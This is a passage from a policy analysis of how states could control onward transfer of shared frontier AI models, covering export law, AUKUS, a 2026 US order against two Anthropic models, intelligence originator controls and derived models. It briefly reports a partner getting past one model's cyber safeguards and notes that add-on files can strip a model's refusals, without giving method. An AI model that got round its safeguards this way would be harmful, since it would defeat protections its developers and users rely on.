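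The wording about officers, employees and agents is more useful for a model than the 1961 ban on disclosure to a "third Government", because it determines whether B's own companies may use the model. Under the arms wording, B's ministries could use it, but an ordinary private company could not unless it was acting as B's agent.

The President may not consent to a transfer unless the United States would itself supply the weapon to the new recipient. For large transfers he must also notify Congress, usually 30 days in advance, or 15 days if the request comes from a NATO member or one of a few other close allies. The first rule would suit state A well because it would stop B from obtaining for C, as a favour between allies, a model that A would have refused to give C directly.

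Denmark and the Netherlands, both US allies, had to wait for American permission before giving Ukraine their American-built F-16 fighters. In August 2023 the United States told them that it would approve the transfers once Ukrainian pilots had finished their training. As the originator, the United States used its right of consent to influence whether and when the transfer took place, and who would be ready to operate the aircraft.

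State Department regulations have a similar effect on sales by private companies. The holder of an American weapon or component needs written approval before changing the end user, end use or destination named in the export licence. A foreign company that builds an American guidance unit into its own missile generally needs American approval to export the missile. If it makes the unit itself from American technical data, its licensing agreement normally contains the same requirement. The United States thus already claims a say over foreign products that contain American parts or derive from American designs, although one American component doesn't give it title to the rest of the missile.

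The US government has had a legal duty since 1996 to check what happens to exported weapons. For commercial sales, the State Department's Blue Lantern programme has embassy staff contact or visit buyers before or after a shipment. They check only a small fraction of licences, choosing those that look risky. Golden Sentry, the Defense Department's programme for government sales, is stricter about the most sensitive equipment, including Stinger and Javelin missiles and some night-vision devices. Staff must account for each of these items by serial number.

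Even this simple check can fail in a war. In January 2024 the Defense Department's Inspector General reported on about $1.7 billion of sensitive equipment that the United States sent to Ukraine. As of June 2023, inventories for about $1.0 billion of it were overdue or incomplete. The Inspector General had not examined whether anyone had diverted the equipment, so the figure is not evidence of theft. American staff were few and could not travel freely near the front.

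An inventory of model weights would be easier to carry out than one of Stinger missiles, but it would prove less. An inspector who finds a Stinger in the right depot knows it has not been moved elsewhere, but B could have other copies of a weights file that is on the right server. An entry in B's register would not rule out other copies either. Inspections could still show whether B was following the security rules at its declared sites.

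### The AUKUS community

Requests for consent take time, and the United States no longer requires many of them from close allies. Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS security partnership in 2021. Since an interim State Department rule took effect on 1 September 2024, approved users in the three countries have been able to export, re-export and retransfer most American defence items among themselves without a licence.

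American firms qualify by registering with the State Department. British and Australian firms must enrol through their own governments, in coordination with the State Department. The exemption covers transfers to or within the three countries. Users must keep records that the State Department can request. Transfers of technologies on an excluded list still need licences, and so do transfers to anyone outside the community. Congress required the State Department to certify, before the exemption could begin, that Britain and Australia had export controls comparable to the American ones.

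The last requirement is probably the most valuable for state A, because a promise by B's government binds only that government, while a law lets B punish an engineer or contractor who gives the weights away. State A could require a comparable law from every state that joins a community for shared models.

Approving users instead of whole countries also addresses the problem of the foreign officer in an American office in 1975, because the list can specify who is covered. But under AUKUS, the partners deliberately give up case-by-case knowledge of where items go. That is tolerable for spare parts and engineering drawings, but for a frontier model, A might let approved users exchange fine-tuned versions freely and still require B to report each new site that stores the full weights.

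### The American control on model weights

Export law, unlike a treaty or sales contract, can apply to people who have not agreed to it, because the exporting state claims jurisdiction over an item even after it leaves the country. In January 2025 the United States applied such controls to model weights for the first time.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added ECCN 4E091, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. Exporting these weights, re-exporting them from one foreign country to another or transferring them within a country required a licence or an exemption.

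The bureau chose training computation as a rough substitute for a model's abilities, and said it would consider better measures. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) reports that no existing model met the threshold when the rule appeared. Several have probably passed it since. The rule also exempted any unpublished model that took fewer operations to train than would be needed to match the best published model, so the exemption covered more models as published ones improved. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when a better one was free to download. An agreement between A and B could use the same idea to end consent rights over old models, which would keep the register of copies manageable.

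Entities headquartered in eighteen partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a licence, even at most of their sites abroad, if the storage facility met set security standards. Applications for anyone else faced a presumption of denial. The bureau argued that the risk from "even one case of diversion" was extreme, because a thief would have the model permanently and could copy it anywhere. The list of partners omitted 19 of NATO's 32 members, including Poland. The Carnegie Endowment warned that the countries left out might regard the conditions as coercion. A consent rule for shared models would create the same resentment if A approved some of B's closest allies and not others.

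The rule also gave the United States jurisdiction over foreign-made models above the threshold if their developers had trained them outside the country on equipment that American export law already covered, which included most advanced AI chips. A company in Paris that had trained such a model on these chips could have needed an American licence to send it to a Brazilian company. This is a very broad version of originator control, because the originator had supplied only the tools. It resembles the American claim on plutonium from a reactor with Kazakh fuel, except that the Paris company had not signed an agreement, as Kazakhstan's customer had.

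Further training did not release a model from control, because the count of operations included fine-tuning and could only rise. A model trained with 9.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have exceeded the threshold after another 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. For foreign-made models, a note in AGORA's copy of the *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) adds that the control includes versions altered by fine-tuning or by quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. The owner also could not avoid the control by doing the extra training on uncontrolled chips.

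Developers who started from published weights had more freedom, because they could add up to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 25 per cent of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher, before the control applied to their private version. The rule included this allowance because a small amount of further training does not make a published model secret.

The count of operations left out the work of collecting training data, so for a small model trained on a large model's answers, it would apparently have included only the small model's own training. Such a model could have fallen well below the threshold while keeping much of the large model's ability. Any agreement on derived models would need a test other than computation to cover them.

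The bureau chose not to place new restrictions on hosted access through applications or programming interfaces. It said that controlling the location of the weights would let people everywhere keep using advanced models. The emergency term proposed for states A and B is based on the same choice.

The paperwork was stricter for chips than for weights. Under the exemption for partners, chip buyers had to sign a certificate promising not to pass the chips to an entity outside the partner countries without the bureau's permission, and not to rent them to outsiders for training models above the threshold. AGORA's text requires no such certificate for weights. Legally the bureau did not need one, since re-export already required a licence or an exemption. State A should still ask for one, so that the recipient's staff know about the restriction and have no excuse for ignoring it.

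No exporter ever had to follow the weights control. Compliance was due to begin on 15 May 2025, but that month the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would rescind it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). There is therefore no evidence of how many licences companies would have requested, how quickly officials would have answered or whether they would have noticed an illegal transfer. In August 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained the exemption that mentioned 4E091.

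### The chip rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, a new rule formally removed ECCN 4E091, along with the claim over foreign-made models and the exemption for partners. The control list no longer has an entry for unpublished weights, but they presumably still come under general export restrictions on embargoed countries and weapons programmes.

The same rule created a stronger control on chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the purpose is to stop companies from evading limits on physical shipments by renting computers in third countries. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such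 as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is based there.

The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors (12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed). It applies to one data centre or to several that share their work, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's computing among linked sites.

The part most relevant to consent rights covers later changes of use. A data centre in Norway, for example, may have bought its chips lawfully for Norwegian customers. If it later starts to provide computing above the limit to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for chips it already owns. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement applies to whoever holds the chips by then, even if they had no part in the original sale. It still applies when a manufacturer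 builds the chips into a foreign-made server.

According to the National Law Review (2026), suppliers that ship chips without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need permission. The bureau also expects suppliers to obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the doubt before going ahead. Data centres that were already providing the restricted service have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence.

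Some of this may change, as the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster describes several of the bureau's statements about the legality of older data centres as contestable. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well the bureau detects changes of use.

The design would nonetheless suit a model better than a single approval at the time of transfer. B's intended use may be harmless when A hands over the weights but different three years later. A's agreement could require B to ask again whenever it changes the model's purpose or serves a new class of user, and could place the same duty on any later holder. A would find breaches harder to detect than the bureau will, because a ministry can give its model a new task without buying anything. A new use of a large data centre may show up in its power bills, supplier contracts or paying customers.

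The American government also keeps some leverage over a data centre that wants more chips. State A would have similar leverage over B only while B wanted newer versions of the model.

The main terms of these regimes are:

| Regime | Transfer | Alteration | Use | Inspection | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943–48 | Mutual consent before telling third parties | No term | Mutual consent before using the weapon against third parties | None; a joint committee reviewed the work | None stated |
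| Section 123 agreements (civil, with states that have no nuclear weapons) | American consent, including for material the recipient produces | Prior approval for enrichment, reprocessing and some other changes | No explosives or other military use | International safeguards, which outlast the agreement | Loss of supply; return of material in some cases |
| American arms law | Consent for any new holder outside the buyer's government and its agents | American parts, and products made from American technical data, stay under control | Consent for a new purpose | Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry checks | Loss of further sales; penalties for firms |
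| AUKUS exemption, since 2024 | Free among approved users, except for excluded technologies; licence needed outside | Ordinary arms rules outside the community | Ordinary arms rules outside the community | Users keep records for the State Department | Ordinary arms penalties |
| ECCN 4E091, 2025–26 (never enforced) | Licence, with an exemption for eighteen partners | Fine-tuned versions stayed under control | General limits on weapons uses and barred users | Security standards for storage sites | Ordinary export penalties, never applied |
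| Chip rule, since November 2026 | Licence if the supplier knows of the restricted use; separate country controls | Chips stay under control inside foreign-made servers | New licence if a data centre changes to the restricted use | Records of checks on the data centre's customers | Export penalties; possible limits on future supply |

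## Who would hold the right of consent over a shared model

An intelligence service that shares a report has usually produced it, so the recipient knows whose consent it needs. But a frontier model normally belongs to a company. If state A gives state B a copy, both the company and A's government, whose export laws bind the company, will want a say in where the copy goes next. A third state may have supplied the chips for training, and the United States claimed a veto on that ground alone in the rule that created ECCN 4E091.

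In June 2026, the American government used its export powers against two models made by Anthropic, an American company. The order lasted only 18 days, but it is a useful example of how a state's veto over a company's model works in practice.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. At this stage the company was still choosing the recipients. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after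 weeks of negotiation.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) described that week how the two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

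Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The restriction covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

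The order was about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Two weeks later Lutnick partly relented. His letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for Mythos, but only for the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The annex covered more than 100 companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026), all of them American, according to Chatham House. Lutnick reserved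 the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on Fable stayed in place even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos, perhaps because it was meant for the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Fable returned worldwide the next day with an extra filter against the technique Amazon had found. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos to its partners abroad.

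### Control over use without a transfer of weights

The June order's wording covered both sending the models abroad and "releasing" them to foreigners, but in practice it controlled hosted access. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary users. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers, including some who might have fixed the problem.

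Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a model in this way is probably not an export, because the user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The Commerce Department could reply that a determined user might copy the model's abilities by distillation. But in a similar case, the export regulations do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

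The department's own advisory opinions also count against it. Three of them, issued between 2009 and 2014, treat remote use of software as outside export control, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law was inadequate. One of the regulations that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but his order applied equally to Canadians.

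A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. The episode is therefore better evidence that a company will obey such controls than that the law allows them. A government that wants a company to stop serving foreigners may not need a strong legal case, because few companies will risk criminal penalties to test a weak one. A request may even be enough. On 26 June OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

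The order took effect within hours because Anthropic could still switch the models off. If Britain had held its own copy of the weights, Lutnick could have forbidden Britain to pass them on and stopped Anthropic from sending updates, but the British copy would have kept running. This gives state B a strong reason to ask for the weights and state A an equally strong reason to refuse, since A would lose the only remedy it can apply without B's help.

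In June, allies asked for or lost only hosted access. Published accounts of the order and the talks that followed do not mention any government giving frontier weights to an ally. This is weak evidence about whether it has ever happened, because two governments could easily keep such a transfer secret. A government can, however, download openly published weights without asking anyone.

### The company and its government

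After 12 June, a foreign organisation that wanted Mythos needed consent from both Anthropic and the Commerce Department. A company may refuse a recipient that competes with it or will not pay, while its government may refuse one that has poor security or ties to parties it distrusts. A company that wants foreign customers will often be more willing to share than its government.

The government's power is also mostly a power to block transfers. An export licence permits a transfer but does not oblige the company to make one, and companies do refuse their governments. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic would not let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government retaliated by putting the company on a national security blacklist. State A therefore can't safely promise B a model until A has a contract with the company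 that made it.

It would be simplest for A's government to hold the right of consent towards B, and to settle the company's conditions before it signs anything. American government arms sales work roughly like this: the government buys the weapon from the manufacturer, sells it to the ally and decides on any later transfer. For a model, the contract between A and the company would need to cover at least the following:

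- the states to which A may later allow a transfer without going back to the company;
- the uses that the company refuses to support, so that B learns of them before it accepts the model;
- payment, and protection of the company's trade secrets;
- what happens to these terms if another firm buys the company or it goes bankrupt.

B would then need to ask only one office. If B had to ask the company and the government separately, each could blame the other for a delay.

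This arrangement gives A's government a lot of power over the company's business, and the June order is a warning about how a government might use it. The order covered foreigners everywhere, and Anthropic received no specific explanation for it, whereas an American agency that refuses to let another share an ORCON document must give written reasons. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). In an August letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), senators asked the administration what standards and legal authority it would use for such restrictions.

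Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to create such a process. An ally has much the same interest in a statute like this as the company does, because A's promises to B are worth little if one of A's ministers can quickly override them.

### The "trusted partners" talks

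The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the order. Around the opening dinner, several delegations spoke to Lutnick about a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Supporters argued that access would help G7 countries build better cyber defences against China and other rivals, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. The talks were exploratory and produced no agreement.

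A diplomatic source told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The choice affects who would hold the right of consent. If France is the partner, the French government can decide which French banks and hospitals use the model, and can answer for them if one misuses it. If the partners are individual companies, the US government chooses them directly, and the French government may have no say over who in France has the model. The AUKUS exemption for arms combines the two approaches, since British and Australian firms enrol through their own governments but the US State Department is also involved.

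The list of 26 June named individual organisations and included no foreign ones. It had no published criteria, so a company or government that Lutnick had left out could not tell what it would have to change. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers". The White House also has a "trusted partner" programme for early access to new models, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about who qualifies.

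### Proposals for allied access

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants Australia and the other Five Eyes countries to get priority access to AI, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. Her proposal would settle who gets access first, but not what they may do with the model.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) expects the United States to offer different allies different versions of its models, and perhaps to keep the most powerful at home. It proposes an agreed framework that would specify what determines each ally's level of access, when the United States may restrict that access and how the ally is protected against a sudden cut-off. The framework would distinguish hosted access from transfers of weights. In return, allies with the better versions would accept common cybersecurity standards,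 report incidents, control their own users and limit onward transfer.

The proposal does not specify those limits on onward transfer. For hosted access, they could be fairly light. B would promise not to resell the service or give accounts to people outside its approved offices, and A could check this against the provider's records. For weights, B would need to accept something like the consent procedure already described, because A would have no records of its own to check.

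Governments have so far signed a much more general agreement. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, adopted the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The passage quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) also mentions "illicit transfer", but a transfer is illicit only if some rule forbids it. Neither report describes a duty to ask the originator before passing a model on. The ten states would have to agree on such a duty separately.

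### The objection to revocable access

Chicago Policy Review also warns that if American restrictions are too broad or unpredictable, allies will build their own models or move closer to China. It therefore argues that withdrawal should be reserved for emergencies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a similar argument about the June order. Allies had seen that they could lose a frontier model overnight, and RUSI expected this to strengthen the push for "AI sovereignty".

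There is some evidence of such a push. A group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed a package of measures on AI and computing. But projects of this size take months to prepare, so the June order is very unlikely to have prompted them. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said that governments had decided to work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't", according to an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. Cohere would gain from such a decision, which makes the executive's statement somewhat weaker evidence of what governments want.

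Building a frontier model is also expensive. Chicago Policy Review doubts that Europe has enough cheap energy, integrated capital or large cloud companies to finance successive generations. Many countries are more likely to adapt an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such a model may be weaker than the best American ones, but its developer cannot switch off a copy that Singapore runs itself.

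The objection is therefore strong against sudden, unexplained withdrawal and much weaker against withdrawal as such. Allies already buy American aircraft that need American spare parts. Many of them would probably accept a hosted model on terms like these:

- A may suspend access at once only for a stated emergency, and must give B its reasons in writing within 24 hours.
- A suspension ends after 30 days unless a minister in A renews it.
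- For any other withdrawal, A gives six months' notice.
- During a suspension, B keeps access to the previous version of the model unless that version has the same fault.

The last term would have been practical in June, because Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout. But an ally can't easily tell whether A will keep such promises. Washington gave allies more reason for doubt when it reportedly asked American developers not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then reversed itself (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

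### A model that several states build together

Middle powers that cannot afford a frontier model alone might pay for one together. Suppose five of them pool money, electricity, data and researchers, and a sixth country asks for a copy of the weights. All five are originators, so they need a rule for deciding whether to consent.

The five states could appoint one of themselves as lead originator. It would store the weights, run the model for the others and answer every request. This is quick, and it leaves only one set of computers to defend. But the other four would depend on the lead's goodwill, much as Anthropic's foreign customers depended on Washington's in June, and they may have joined the project to escape that kind of dependence.

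The states could decide by majority instead, but a state in the minority might have contributed military files or medical records to the training data. Nobody can reliably remove that contribution from the weights before they are passed on, so the outvoted state would bear a risk it had refused.

Each state could instead have a veto, as Britain and the United States did in 1950 for military information of joint origin. With only two parties, the second veto blocks few additional requests, but the chance of approval falls quickly as more states join. If each state agrees to 90 per cent of requests, and they decide independently, the chance that two agree is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. For five it is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent, and for ten it is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35 per cent. For five states to jointly approve 90 per cent of requests, each would have to agree about 98 per cent of the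 time.

Vetoes also catch more mistakes. Suppose that a request is dangerous, and that each state has a 70 per cent chance of noticing and objecting. A lead state acting alone would block it 70 per cent of the time. If any of five states could block it, the chance that all of them would miss the danger is 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.2 per cent. On the same assumptions, the possible rules compare as follows:

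| Rule | Ordinary request approved, five states | Ordinary request approved, ten states | Dangerous request blocked, five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead originator decides | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Simple majority must agree | 99% | 99.8% | 84% |
| Four-fifths must agree | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| Every state must agree | 59% | 35% | 99.8% |

These figures assume that the five object independently, but allies often trust and distrust the same countries. With a veto each, they would jointly approve 90 per cent of requests if they always objected to the same ones, and only 50 per cent if no two ever objected to the same one. The figures for dangerous requests are probably too optimistic, because the five might all rely on one laboratory's assessment of the model or one service's report on the recipient, and an error there would make five vetoes little better than one.

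The four-fifths rule does well on both counts and would suit hosted access, which the group can withdraw after a mistake. For the weights, a veto for each state is safer, because the group cannot take them back once they are shared. The five could make the veto less burdensome by agreeing a list of approved recipients at the start, so that routine requests need no vote. They should also require a state that objects to give a security reason in writing, because it might otherwise use its veto to win a concession on fishing or tariffs.

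Even a veto restrains only states that follow the rules. If each of the five holds a copy of the model, any one of them can give it away, whatever the others have decided. Keeping the weights in one state reduces that risk but makes the others dependent on the host again.

The agreement also needs a rule on whether a state that leaves keeps its veto. A permanent veto would let the state obstruct a project it no longer pays for, but if the veto ended immediately, the state's data could end up, inside the model's weights, in a country it distrusts. A reasonable compromise would be to let the state keep a veto over the versions it helped to train until openly published models have caught up with them.

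All this assumes that the five trained the model from scratch. If they started from an American company's private weights, the company and the American government would probably want vetoes too. If each of the seven veto holders independently approved 90 per cent of requests, the group would approve fewer than half of them.

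## How control follows derived reports and derived models

A recipient seldom passes on exactly what it received. An intelligence analyst reads ten reports and writes an eleventh, and a government that obtains an AI model will usually train it further before giving it to anyone else. If the originator's control covered only the original, the recipient could escape it with a little rewriting, but extending control to everything the original influenced would soon give the originator a say over most of the recipient's work.

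### Extraction and cleared versions

American intelligence agencies call the reuse of controlled material in another document "extraction". Under ODNI's guidance on ORCON, a report that incorporates ORCON information "in whole or in part" may go only to the authorised recipients of the original, unless the originator approves others. The rule covers the information as well as the wording, so an analyst can't avoid it by paraphrasing.

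Suppose the CIA sends the DIA an ORCON report in which an official at a foreign transport ministry describes a plan to close a port. A DIA analyst mentions the closure in one sentence of a 20-page study of shipping. The whole study can go only to people who could have received the CIA report. To send it further, the analyst has to delete the sentence, ask the CIA for permission, or use a version of the fact that the CIA has already cleared for more readers.

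The usual cleared version is a tearline, named after the line on a printed report below which a reader could tear off the less sensitive part. ODNI's directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* sets the policy and replaced guidelines from 2004. By the directive's definition, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2012), a tearline gives the substance of a more tightly controlled report "without identifying sensitive sources, methods, or other operational information". In the port example, it might include the government's plan to close the port next week but leave out the official.

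An agency that marks a report ORCON must separate the substance from the source in this or a similar way. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) adds that a tearline should have the lowest classification that still protects the source. It also mentions portion marking, which labels each paragraph separately so that an analyst can see which parts of a report are safe to reuse.

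The originator has to approve the cleared version, because the analyst may not recognize which details could identify the source. The date of the closure may look harmless even if only four people in the ministry knew it. Some reports have no useful cleared version, because so few people knew the main fact that any wording of it would point to the source.

### Controls that copies inherit

With paper documents, this system relies on people to read and obey the markings. When American researchers tried to make computers enforce it, they found that neither standard kind of access control was suitable.

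Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who may read it. But someone who copies the contents into a new file owns that file and can show it to anyone. Mandatory access control prevents this because copies inherit the original's label, which ordinary users cannot change. However, these labels have the same meaning for everyone, while each ORCON document can have a different originator and set of readers, so a large agency might need thousands of separate labels.

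*Beyond the pale of MAC and DAC* (McCollum, Messing and Notargiacomo, 1990) proposed "owner-retained" control, under which nobody can extend access to data without the owner's agreement. *Originator Control in Usage Control* (Park and Sandhu, 2002) places originator control between mandatory and discretionary access control. Restrictions pass to derived documents, as under mandatory control, but they can vary by document and reader, and only the originator can change them.

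A simple version of this can be written with sets. Let *R*(*d*) be the permitted readers of a document *d*, and *O*(*d*) its originators. If a program reads documents *d*<sub>1</sub> to *d*<sub>n</sub> and then writes a new document *e*, the computer assigns:

- *R*(*e*) = *R*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*d*<sub>n</sub>), the readers whom every source permits;
- *O*(*e*) = *O*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *O*(*d*<sub>n</sub>), all the originators of all the sources.

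Whoever wrote *e* can remove readers from the list but can add one only if all the originators agree.

Sandhu and Suri (1992), in *Implementation Considerations for the Typed Access Matrix Model in a Distributed Environment*, use an example with three users to show why copies are hard to control. Tom writes a document and lets Dick read it. The computer can easily stop Dick from giving Harry access to Tom's file, but it also has to stop Dick from copying the text into a new file and giving Harry the copy. Their design gives Dick only a "confined" right to read, which he uses to start a separate program that can read Tom's document but cannot write to or create any file. They note that a less strict design could allow copies and extracts that stay under Tom's control.

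The design assumes that Dick is honest. It protects Tom against hidden malicious software running in Dick's name, but it does not stop Dick from reading the document and telephoning Harry. Assuming honesty is reasonable inside one agency, whose staff all answer to the same management. It is much less reasonable for a model's weights in state B, where the government that might want to break the rule also runs the computers.

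Park and Sandhu tried to extend originator control to computers that the originator does not run. The recipient gets an encrypted file that opens only in trusted software, and only with a licence that the originator has issued or authorised. The originator can approve further sharing in advance by including in a licence the right to issue more licences, or it can decide each request separately. In one variant, a new reader must first get a "license-requesting ticket" from the current holder and present it to the originator as evidence that the holder also agrees. The scheme depends on the trusted software resisting attack by the machine's owner, which Park and Sandhu concede is hard to achieve. They also leave open how an originator would revoke a right once granted.

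US government computer systems now routinely handle some of these controls. ODNI's *ORCON Need-To-Know Access* specifies how systems should compare a file's marking with the requester's attributes, so that different agencies reach the same decision. The requirement for the originator's permission applies to software as well as to people.

### Why labels accumulate

The set rule is safe, but it makes documents steadily harder to share. Suppose an analyst uses three reports. The first may go to Britain, Canada and Norway, the second to Britain, Norway and Poland, and the third to Britain, Canada and Poland. Only Britain is on all three lists, so the finished study can go only there. If Norway asks for it, the analyst needs approval from the originators, even if the report that excluded Norway supplied only one footnote.

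Labels can also persist after a program has finished using the material that required them. If a word processor opens a controlled report, a strict system will attach the report's restrictions to everything the program writes afterwards, because it can't trace which sentences came from the report. One remedy is to drop the restrictions when the program closes and the computer clears the program's memory.

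Neither deleting the offending sentence nor clearing the memory works well for AI models. Training combines every example into the same set of numbers, so a model has no paragraphs to mark separately. If B fine-tunes a model on files that include reports from twelve foreign services, the strict rule would make all twelve originators of the new model, along with A. Each service could refuse to let another country have the model, even if its reports made up a tiny part of the training data.

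### Six things that B might make from A's model

A compressed copy is the easiest derived model to classify. Quantization can store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks two terabytes of weights to half a terabyte. Almost every weight changes slightly, but the model can do nearly the same work. A's consent should apply to the compressed copy as it does to the original. The lapsed American export control, ECCN 4E091, applied to compressed copies in the same way.

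Fine-tuning a model is like reproducing a controlled report in full and adding a few pages. The new version may behave differently, but it would not exist without A's weights and still depends on most of what they contain, so it too should stay under A's control.

An add-on file from low-rank adaptation contains none of the original weights. But B's engineers produced it by running A's model and correcting its errors, so it is fitted to that model, like notes that cite a secret report by paragraph number. If state C already has A's model, the file could give C an ability that A never agreed to, or remove the model's refusals. B should therefore be allowed to share the file only with holders whom A has approved for both the base model and the new purpose.

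Nobody can separate the contributions to a merged model, so under the set rule every supplier has to consent. That is burdensome, but B can avoid it by keeping a copy of each model from before the merger.

Distillation is harder to classify, because it copies none of A's weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, demonstrated it in January 2025 by fine-tuning smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 training examples prepared with its large reasoning model, R1. One of these, based on Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. R1, with 671 billion weights, scored 79.8 per cent. The smaller model's weights were derived only from Alibaba's model, although much of its skill in mathematics came from R1.

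Hosted access doesn't prevent distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for training. Anthropic competes with all three, and its count doesn't show how much their models improved as a result. But the accusation suggests that a state worried about distillation should address it in the contract, whichever form of access it offers.

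A should not control ordinary outputs, such as a translated letter or a budget summary. A did not produce the information in them, and B could hardly use the model if each one needed A's permission. The exception is a collection of outputs that B makes or keeps to train another model. A single answer from that collection may be an ordinary memo, so the label has to depend on what B does with the answers.

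### Four ways to decide what counts as derived

An agreement could classify these products by the descent of their weights, by the share of computation that each side contributed, by how much of the original's ability they retain, or by a list written into the contract. The approaches give different results:

| Product | Descent of weights | Share of training compute | Retained capability | Contract that names distillation |
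|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Derived | Derived | Nearly always derived | Derived |
| Fine-tuned model | Derived | Derived unless B adds a great deal | Usually derived | Derived |
| Add-on file | Not derived on its own | Unclear | Derived only when joined to the base | Derived if the contract names it |
| Merged model | Derived from every model used | Depends on who trained the parts | Depends on the result | Derived |
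| Distilled model | Not derived | Depends on whether A's own training counts | Often derived | Derived |
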